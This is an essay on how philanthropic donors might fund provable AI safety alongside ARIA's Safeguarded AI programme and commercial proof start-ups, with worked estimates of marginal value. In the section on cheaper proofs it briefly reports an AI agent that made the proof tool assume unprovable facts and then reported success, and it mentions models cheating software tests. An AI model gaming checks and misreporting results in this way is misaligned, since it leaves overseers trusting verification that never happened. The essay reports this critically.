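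Proposals that just miss out can still be worth funding. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government funded some medical research with an unexpected budget increase. A study cited in Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* found that the results of this research were 7–43% worse than those of normally funded research, depending on the measure. If the same were true of alignment research, and a funded project did 10 units of good per pound, the next project would do 5.7 to 9.3, which is still more than the 5 units from the next-best grant in the earlier examples. But alignment is a much smaller field than medical research, so the quality of its proposals may fall faster.

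Coefficient Giving seems to see hiring as a possible limit for Resolution, since about a third of its grant depends partly on hiring. But it committed the other $108m without that condition, so it must have thought Resolution could use at least that much. The grant also shows that a capable founding team can appear when a funder offers enough money on flexible terms, at least for theory-led research. ARIA's deadline had passed eight months before Resolution's founders announced their plans.

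A group can also run short of cash after it has won grants. Zeroth Research, a non-profit in Birmingham, develops software for verifying AI systems that control physical equipment. In an undated appeal on Manifund, *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, it asked for donations to pay salaries and bills on time because payments on two existing grants were in arrears. A donor who covered this gap would keep the researchers at work without having to replace the grants.

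### What investors are already paying for

Commercial money for automated proof now far exceeds ARIA's budget. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the start-up Axiom raised $200m in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6bn, and that its competitor Harmonic has raised a $120m round. Both companies began with mathematics. Axiom now also plans to check code that AI has written, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026), and Harmonic has expanded into software and chip design, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*.

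Newer companies are starting with software. &Truth raised $70m in October to build tools that check code in many programming languages (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). A month later, the London start-up Sequent raised $2.2m from investors including Jaan Tallinn's Metaplanet. Sequent, which is not connected to the non-profit that became Resolution, has a proof-searching tool called Alan (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

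These four rounds total about $392m, or £300m at $1.30 to the pound. Some of that money will go to mathematics, marketing and other things that don't improve safety. Even so, a philanthropist who gave £1m for general-purpose proof search would add only about 0.3% to what these companies have raised.

Companies have good reasons to keep paying for proofs about code. Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) reports that Sequent will begin with smart contracts. These programs control money on a blockchain, so a single bug can cost their owners a fortune. Harmonic's *Aristotle*, the web page for its proof tool, advertises a case in which the tool found chip bugs that appeared only after 110,000 cycles. AI developers also want better proof search for training their models. Dalrymple told ARIA that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than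 ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

A donor who pays for a proof that a bank or chip company would have bought mostly saves that company money. However, investors could lose interest, and a start-up can fail or abandon safety work for a better market.

### What customers may not buy

The market may do less for specifications, world models, open tools and safety cases. Clancy explains the general reason: a company weighs the cost of research against the benefits to itself and ignores the benefits to everyone else. About a third of the US government's research and development spending goes to basic research, compared with 7% of the private sector's.

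Specifications are the least clear case, because companies have started to sell them. A customer can describe a property to Harmonic's tool in plain English, such as "The response is never longer than the request", and the AI writes it as a theorem. Companies will probably supply many such specifications, since a customer knows roughly what the software should do and loses money if it goes wrong. They have less reason to work out how much blackout risk the public would accept, because the people who bear that risk aren't the ones buying the proof. A regulator could require a grid operator to work this out, and the operator might then pay for it.

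World models have a similar problem. A grid operator might well pay for an accurate model of its own grid, and a drug company for a model of its supply chain. Neither gains much by publishing its model in a reusable form, and the grid operator might worry about helping attackers. A donor could pay for the reusable parts, but would also need the operator's data and engineers.

A company can profit from building open tools if they bring customers to its paid products. Kim reports that &Truth is building on Lean and other open-source projects, and plans to release its own foundational libraries as open source. But the plan is only a few months old, and the company could keep the most useful software to itself or stop maintaining the libraries. It is also hiring from the same small community as everyone else. According to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*,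 its founders include the computer scientists Clark Barrett of Stanford and Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore. The company might therefore produce open tools that a foundation would otherwise have funded, while making it harder for the foundation to hire people for other projects.

Safety cases for AI systems look least likely to come from the market. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An AI developer would pay for one if customers, insurers or regulators demanded it, but an honest one might also delay a profitable product. Ammann observes that a proof has little value unless others, such as regulators, are willing to rely on it. They also need to know that the proof applies to the system they are assessing. A start-up has little reason to establish rules for this that also cover its competitors'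 proofs.

However, companies will pay to secure some of the software around AI models. Donaldson's ARIA-funded project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. Businesses depend on that software, and a fault could expose one customer's queries to another, so verification has commercial value. But even a perfect proof would show only that the software computes the model's next word correctly, and the model could still give dangerous advice.

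### When proofs get cheap

AI has cut the working time needed to produce some verified software by more than a factor of ten. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified security software for the German company secunet under a person's supervision. For FrodoKEM, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, supervising the agents took roughly six hours, a fortieth of the six weeks or so that a junior developer had needed for a comparable implementation and proof. Allowing for review and for preparing the agents' instructions, Philipp estimates the saving at 20–40 times.

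This is a single comparison, and the proof covered only run-time errors such as overflows, not whether FrodoKEM computed the right answer. The agent had written an encoding routine that was correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM, and only standard test data exposed the error in the larger ones. In another program, for secure remote login, the agent swapped two inputs when calculating encryption keys. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the inputs. An agent also told the proof tool to assume facts it couldn't prove, then reported success. Human review caught this.

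As proofs get cheaper, this kind of checking takes up more of the work. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe the problem with two rates. If a field has a budget $B$ and each proof costs $g$, it can produce $B/g$ proofs. If its experts have $H$ hours and each specification needs $a$ hours, they can check $H/a$ specifications. The number of components that it can both prove and check is the smaller of the two:

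$$\min\left(\frac{B}{g},\ \frac{H}{a}\right)$$

Suppose a field has £5m a year for proofs and five experts who each have 1,600 hours to write and check specifications. Each component needs 400 of those hours, and AI cuts the cost of proving it from £500,000 to £50,000. Leaving aside the experts' pay:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Components the budget could prove | 10 | 100 |
| Components the experts could specify and check | 20 | 20 |
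| Components finished | 10 | 20 |
| Gain from another £500,000 for proofs | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from another expert | 0 | 4 |

The original £5m now achieves twice as much, but £4m of it is left over, so the next pound for proofs would add nothing. A donor who looked only at the lower cost per component might still conclude that proofs had become a better use of money.

OpenAI's results from August 2026 show that the remaining human work can be small but difficult. The company released machine-checked proofs of ten results in mathematics and computer science, at a reported computing cost of under $2,000 per problem. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs were 379 times as large as the statements a person would need to read. But those statements contained 218 definitions that OpenAI had written for the purpose rather than taken from the standard library. Four weeks later, people still disagreed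 about whether one result, with a statement only 223 lines long, answered the intended question. Few people knew both the mathematics and Lean well enough to settle the dispute.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that software will have the same shortage, and that no machine can remove it. A computer can check that a formal specification matches what people want only if someone has first written down formally what they want, and then that statement needs checking too. It follows that a person has to make a judgement somewhere, but not that the judgement must take 400 hours. Their assumption that the supply of experts is fixed holds for a few years at most.

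AI can already do some of the checking. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, AI agents could submit proofs that a specification was faulty. These proofs exposed 38 defects in nine of the 43 tasks. The defects included specifications that contradicted each other or asked for something impossible. But the method wouldn't find a consistent specification that left out the order of two inputs.

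AI is less reliable at writing specifications from scratch. An audit in *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark based on real software problems, rejected between a third and a half of the specifications that AI models wrote as a separate task, and nearly two thirds of those they wrote when doing the whole job. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) still describes the cost of writing specifications as a fundamental limit on the use of verification. ARIA's tooling budget pays for software to help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases, so better tools may relieve the shortage, but somebody will still need to pay experts to use them.

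The shortage will also vary between projects. Donaldson thinks the software that runs language models has an unusually clean specification, because the next word is a well-defined mathematical function of the model and the preceding text. A team verifying that software could use far more cheap proof labour before running out of specifications than a team verifying a grid controller, which might run out almost at once.

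### Waiting, upkeep and computing

A grant for proofs can look wasteful a year later if verification has become cheaper. Suppose £1m verifies two components now, and both will be obsolete in five years. The grant buys ten component-years of protection. If the cost halves within a year, a donor who waits until then can protect four components for four years each, or 16 component-years. Waiting buys more protection whenever the cost falls by more than $1/T$ in the first year, where $T$ is the number of years a proof made now would be useful. In this example, $1/T$ is 20%.

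The calculation changes if the early proof prevents a disaster or teaches people how to do the next proof. It also doesn't apply to experts' work on specifications, unless AI makes that work cheaper too. A donor who delays funding a specification for a year may lose a year of protection without saving any money.

AI could also preserve the value of old proofs. When the seL4 team added one feature to their verified kernel, they spent about a person-year updating its proofs. Donaldson points to growing evidence that AI models are good at such repairs. A foundation that paid for a proof years ago might get more from it than expected, provided somebody still maintains the software and checks that each new specification is right.

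Projects can be expensive even when labour is cheap, because AI agents need computing. Philipp's agents used only about €150 of computing across three programs, while ARIA lets its cybersecurity teams budget up to £200,000 for each eight-week cycle. Donaldson warns that large-scale work requires access to the best models and has high computing costs. A university group with good specifications could still lack money for computing, which, unlike expertise, a donor can buy for it quickly.

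## If governments fund provable safety, what should philanthropists do?

A philanthropist who can fund anything in AI safety should usually leave general-purpose proof tools to ARIA and investors. Grants that make those tools more useful are a better choice, such as grants to write specifications for AI systems or to maintain open software after 2027. A separate programme with ARIA's original aims makes sense only for a donor who can noticeably raise the chance of success, and an independent review of those aims would be a cheaper way to start.

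### Leave the proofs to the state

The Rockefeller Foundation was central to American science funding in the first half of the twentieth century, but decided in the early 1960s that basic science was now a federal responsibility, according to *Why Philanthropy Is America's Unique Research Advantage* in Issues in Science and Technology. It turned to overpopulation and agriculture, and helped create the Green Revolution, the rise in crop yields that many people credit with saving around a billion lives. The foundation had already been funding crop research in Mexico since 1943, but it could do more for agriculture once it no longer felt responsible for basic science.

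If a donor left provable safety today, the field would still have other rich backers. ARIA has fully funded its tools, and investors have put about five times ARIA's budget into companies that automate proofs. Suppose that, because of this funding, the donor's next grant for proof tools would do only 3 units of good per pound, while a grant for AI safety work that no government funds would do 5. Moving £10m from proof tools to the unfunded work would then add 20 million units of good, even if the donor still thinks provable safety is important.

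But governments can lose interest too. Growth in US federal science funding slowed after 1975, and it took until 2013 for six foundations to form an alliance to bring more private money back to basic science. If ARIA doesn't follow Safeguarded AI with something similar, verification teams could break up within months.

AI safety funders can return much faster than that, as Coefficient Giving showed when it took six weeks to decide on Resolution. But they can't return to a team that has broken up, so a donor who leaves might still pay to keep a few good people together. Suppose employing a team for a year costs £1m, and its work that year would do half as much good as spending the money on the donor's next-best grant. Keeping the team then effectively costs £0.5m. If rebuilding it later would cost an extra £3m, keeping it is worthwhile when the chance that it would otherwise break up and the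 donor would later need it is more than one in six.

Moving money out of provable safety also helps only if it would do more good elsewhere. UK AISI is due to receive another £120m, and people newly rich from AI could soon fund much of the safety work that now lacks money. A donor who moved to one of those areas could find it just as well funded as provable safety.

### Pay for what ARIA doesn't buy

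ARIA has put about £39m into tooling, and a donor could make that money go further by paying for things the tools need. However, ARIA already does something about nearly everything a donor might think of:

| Possible grant | What ARIA does already | What a philanthropist could add |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, small grants | Offers seed grants | Faster decisions, and projects outside ARIA's interests |
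| Teams abroad | Can fund them, but must consider the benefit to the UK | Work that mainly benefits other countries |
| Policy work | Funds research on how to govern the tools | Campaigns for laws that require or recognise proofs |
| Independent criticism | Pays a red team to attack what its teams build | Reviews of whether ARIA chose the right goals |
| Specifications for AI systems | Funds tools and methods for writing them | Specifications for particular systems |
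| Upkeep after 2027 | Lists it as an unanswered question | Maintainers' salaries |

ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* advertises seed funding in the same research area as Safeguarded AI, which weakens the case for philanthropists to make small grants there. A donor would need to be faster than ARIA or have different tastes. Donors can move quickly, as Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes a grant that went from proposal to approval in three days.

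Independent criticism is harder for ARIA to buy. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, told UK Parliament that an agency like ARIA might be tempted to disguise its failures to make its success rate look higher. ARIA's red team can report that a component is insecure, but it has no mandate to argue that the programme should be verifying something else. A critic whom ARIA doesn't pay can make that argument more freely.

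Specifications are a more promising gap for philanthropists to fill. Ammann wants ways for the people affected by a system to discuss which risks they would accept, and methods for combining their preferences. Even with a perfect method, somebody still has to bring together, for example, a grid operator, a regulator and the public in a particular region to decide how much blackout risk is acceptable, then turn the answer into mathematics.

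The best objection to all these grants is that a donor who fills every gap in a public programme may be paying for things someone else would have funded. Suppose ARIA's open tools do 20 million units of good a year if they are maintained, which costs £1m a year, and lose a quarter of their value each year if they are not. Three years of maintenance would preserve about 25 million units for £3m, or 8.4 units per pound. If the money this frees for other funders does no good for AI safety, maintenance beats a next-best grant worth 5 units per pound only when the chance that someone else would have paid is below about 41%. A start-up that builds its products on the tools might well pay to maintain them.

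Before ARIA's contracts end, a foundation can reduce this risk by asking ARIA and the companies that use its tools what they will maintain. It could then offer to pay only for the useful parts that nobody else wants to support. The tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default, so the foundation could maintain a copy without taking over the programme. Some risk would remain, because a company might keep quiet in the hope that the foundation will pay.

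### Keep a separate bet

If ARIA is the only large funder of guarantees for AI systems, its shift towards cybersecurity changes the field. ARIA told Parliament that it would stop some projects and redirect others as it learned. That is sensible for ARIA, but it could leave an unfinished idea without any funding. A second funder can continue to support such an idea. Coefficient Giving says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was making technical safety grants before Coefficient Giving expanded its own.

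How much a second programme adds depends on whether it can succeed where the first one fails. Suppose ARIA and a foundation each have a 5% chance of finding a practical way to certify powerful AI. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, so the foundation adds 4.75 percentage points. Now suppose there is only a 10% chance that such a method exists, and that each funder independently has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. Each still has a 5% chance alone, but together they have a 7.5% chance, so the foundation adds only 2.5 points. It would add even less by hiring similar people to try the same approach.

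The foundation might also revive something ARIA was right to drop. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award largely because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply the capabilities, and that reason applies equally to a foundation. ARIA's doubts about a gatekeeper for powerful AI, however, rest partly on Ammann's forecast that countries won't agree on one in time, which a donor could reasonably dispute.

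ARIA may not stay focused on cybersecurity. Ammann plans to move on to systems that control physical processes as the tools improve, perhaps with another funding call in 2027. A foundation that launched its own power-grid programme now could find ARIA funding the same work a year later.

For these reasons, I would start with an independent judgement rather than an independent programme.

Someone needs to keep checking whether ARIA's original aim is still worth pursuing, and a foundation could pay a few experts who receive no ARIA funding to do that each year. At £200,000, each review would cost a fiftieth as much as a £10m programme, and it would help the foundation decide whether to launch such a programme.

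### A small chance of a large success

Donors who back long shots often cite an essay on "hits-based giving" that Holden Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Karnofsky compares a $1m grant that will certainly prevent 500 early deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so they are equally good. If a few enormous successes account for most of what philanthropy achieves, donors should accept many failures to find them. Philanthropists are well placed to do this because they don't have to make a profit or justify each grant to a wide audience.

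It is less clear how often such bets succeed. Karnofsky admits that the famous examples may reflect survivorship bias, since people remember successes and forget failures. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study of the success rate and offered $1,500 to get it done. Coefficient Giving now says its estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose a safer grant.

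Even a correct estimate of the odds doesn't show that a grant adds anything. Karnofsky gives the example of Katharine McCormick, who by one account was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Her money would have mattered much less if a government had been about to pay for the same research, even though the pill would have been just as important. Karnofsky advises funders to "hesitate to fund" projects that suit another funder, because they may be acting only slightly sooner than that funder or backing something it rejected for good reasons.

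A donor should therefore count only the added probability of success:

$$\text{value of the grant} = (q_1 - q_0)\,V$$

Here $q_0$ is the chance of success without the grant, $q_1$ is the chance with it, and $V$ is the value of success. Suppose ARIA's £59m gives the field a 5% chance of finding a way to certify powerful AI, and a foundation's £10m would raise that chance to 5.5%. The same £10m would do 50 million units of good elsewhere, at 5 units per pound.

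| Value of success (units) | If the donor wrongly counts the whole 5.5% | If the donor counts the added 0.5 points | Same £10m elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 110 million | 10 million | 50 million |
| 10 billion | 550 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| 20 billion | 1,100 million | 100 million | 50 million |

The grant breaks even if success is worth 10 billion units. A donor who credited the grant with the whole 5.5% would put the break-even value at about 0.9 billion, about one-eleventh of the correct figure. If success is worth 2 billion, that donor would think the grant is more than twice as good as the alternative when it is a fifth as good.

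Nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 5.5% chance by intuition, so the donor should ask which obstacle the £10m would remove. Suppose success requires good tools, which have a 25% chance, and good specifications, which have a 20% chance if the tools work. If the £10m raises the chance of good specifications to 22%, the overall chance of success rises from 5% to 5.5%. If the tools had a 50% chance of working, the same grant would add one percentage point instead of half a point. ARIA's spending on tools can therefore make a low-odds grant for specifications more attractive, even though it makes another low-odds grant for tools less so.

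### Do foundations still need to be the experimenters?

The political theorist Rob Reich gives philanthropists another reason to stay. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, he asks what could justify foundations, which let rich people influence public life without much accountability. He answers that foundations can make discoveries on society's behalf. Politicians who pay for experiments may lose votes when the experiments fail, and companies need to show results to stay in business. Foundations face neither pressure, so they can try risky ideas for decades.

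In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich describes successful projects as auditioning for public funding. Andrew Carnegie helped create more than 1,500 American public libraries, usually on condition that the town contributed 10% a year. After the programme ended, people valued the libraries enough to want their towns to take full responsibility for them.

CSIP's *Just Giving*, a review of Reich's book, notes that this defence covers only work that neither the state nor the market is likely to do. That is a problem here because the UK government designed ARIA to do what Reich wants from foundations. *The Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, part of the law behind ARIA, lets the agency favour research that "carries a high risk of failure". Official notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) describe a promise of long-term support for risky ideas and plans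 to spend £800m on an independent research funder.

Emma Saunders-Hastings raises a similar objection in her Boston Review response, *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*. She questions the need to leave discovery to the rich and suggests public discovery grants, with juries or lotteries to choose the winners. In his reply, Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich agrees that governments should fund discovery too, but thinks foundations are better protected from politics and cost taxpayers less.

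Saving taxpayers money is no reason for a safety donor to fund provable safety. If ARIA would otherwise fund unrelated science, its spending on provable safety takes nothing from other safety work, whereas the donor's might. Protecting the research from political pressure is a better reason. ARIA chooses its own programmes, but Grove (2026), in *how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, asks how the agency can prove its worth while the government curtails other research funding. Under that pressure, an agency might prefer a verified program it can show next year to a specification method that takes ten years to become useful. ARIA gave other reasons for its move to cybersecurity, so this is a future risk rather than an explanation for that move.

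Foundations can also make longer commitments. Safeguarded AI will end after about three and a half years. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* raises the question of whether discovery requires foundations that last for ever. Provable safety doesn't seem to need a perpetual foundation, since support promised until 2035 would outlast two more programmes of the same length.

Reich's argument therefore supports long commitments and independent criticism better than it supports taking more risks, since ARIA can already do that. It also assumes that foundations use their freedom, but Reich cites several people with experience of foundations who think most are too cautious. Provable safety may even reverse the order of funding for Carnegie's libraries, because the state has paid for the experiment and the programme's tools may need philanthropic money when it ends.

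### Matching, pooled funds and paying for results

Carnegie's terms suggest a way to share the cost of upkeep. A foundation could offer £2m to a new maintenance organisation if a public body promises £200,000 a year. After ten years, each would have paid £2m. But the offer will draw in public money only if the foundation would withdraw it without that promise.

Matching offers between donors have the same weakness. Coefficient Giving has occasionally matched other donors' gifts one for one, to encourage organisations to find more funders. A donor who responds to such an offer adds a matching pound only if Coefficient Giving would otherwise have kept that pound or spent it on something less useful.

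Pooled funds such as the Alignment Project suit funders who agree on what they want, but they replace several judgements with one, which defeats the purpose of choosing grants independently. In AI policy, Coefficient Giving typically advises donors on their own grants instead of creating pooled funds, because policy groups need a variety of funders.

Funders can also promise to pay for results. In an advance market commitment, they agree to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or to top up its price, if it meets a standard they set in advance. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5bn for pneumococcal vaccines on these terms. The vaccines that qualified have since reached more than 200 million children, though some of those children would probably have received a vaccine eventually without the promise.

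A foundation could offer £2m to the first team that verifies an AI controller for a real power grid. It would pay nothing if every team failed, but it might pay for a success that would have happened anyway. Suppose the chance of success is 30% with the prize and 20% without it. The expected cost of the prize is £600,000, but it raises the chance of success by only ten percentage points. The expected cost per extra success is therefore £6m, three times the size of the prize.

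The foundation could reduce the waste by excluding work that ARIA has already funded. It should also hold back some of the prize money until outside experts have attacked the specification, because a team could otherwise win by proving something easy that leaves out the main dangers. Even a well-designed prize would suit companies with investors better than university groups, which need to pay salaries before they have results.

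### How to judge one proposal

Suppose a university group asks a foundation for £600,000 to write and test a specification for an AI system that balances a regional power grid. The foundation could take these steps:

1. Write down what the money would produce and who would use it. If no grid operator has agreed to try the specification, make the grant depend on finding one.
2. List what other funders have already committed to similar work, and estimate the project's value with all of that in place. ARIA's tools might make the specification more useful, while its research on writing specifications might make part of the project redundant. Suppose the foundation settles on 10 units of good per pound.
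3. Ask ARIA, UK AISI and the grid operator whether they would pay, when, and what else they would do with the money. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the operator would pay a year later. Starting a year earlier is worth 2 units per pound, and the operator's freed money is worth 0.5.
4. Find out who has turned the project down, and why. A rejection because it fell outside a programme's scope matters less than one from reviewers who thought the method wouldn't work.
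5. Calculate what the grant adds. Here it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.5 + 2), or 7.75 units per pound. For a long shot, multiply the added chance of success by the value of success instead.
6. Compare the result with the next-best grant, then try less flattering numbers. At 7.75, the project beats an alternative worth 5. If the project and the earlier start are each worth half as much as the foundation thought, the result falls to 3.95 and the project loses.
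7. If a plausible change reverses the decision, pay for a smaller first stage. The foundation could spend £100,000 on a draft and an outside attempt to find faults in it, and release the other £500,000 only if the draft holds up.
8. Tell other funders how much the foundation will pay and for how long, and record what it expects to happen. A year later, check whether anyone else has paid for similar work. Do this for rejected proposals too, because they show what happens without the foundation's money.
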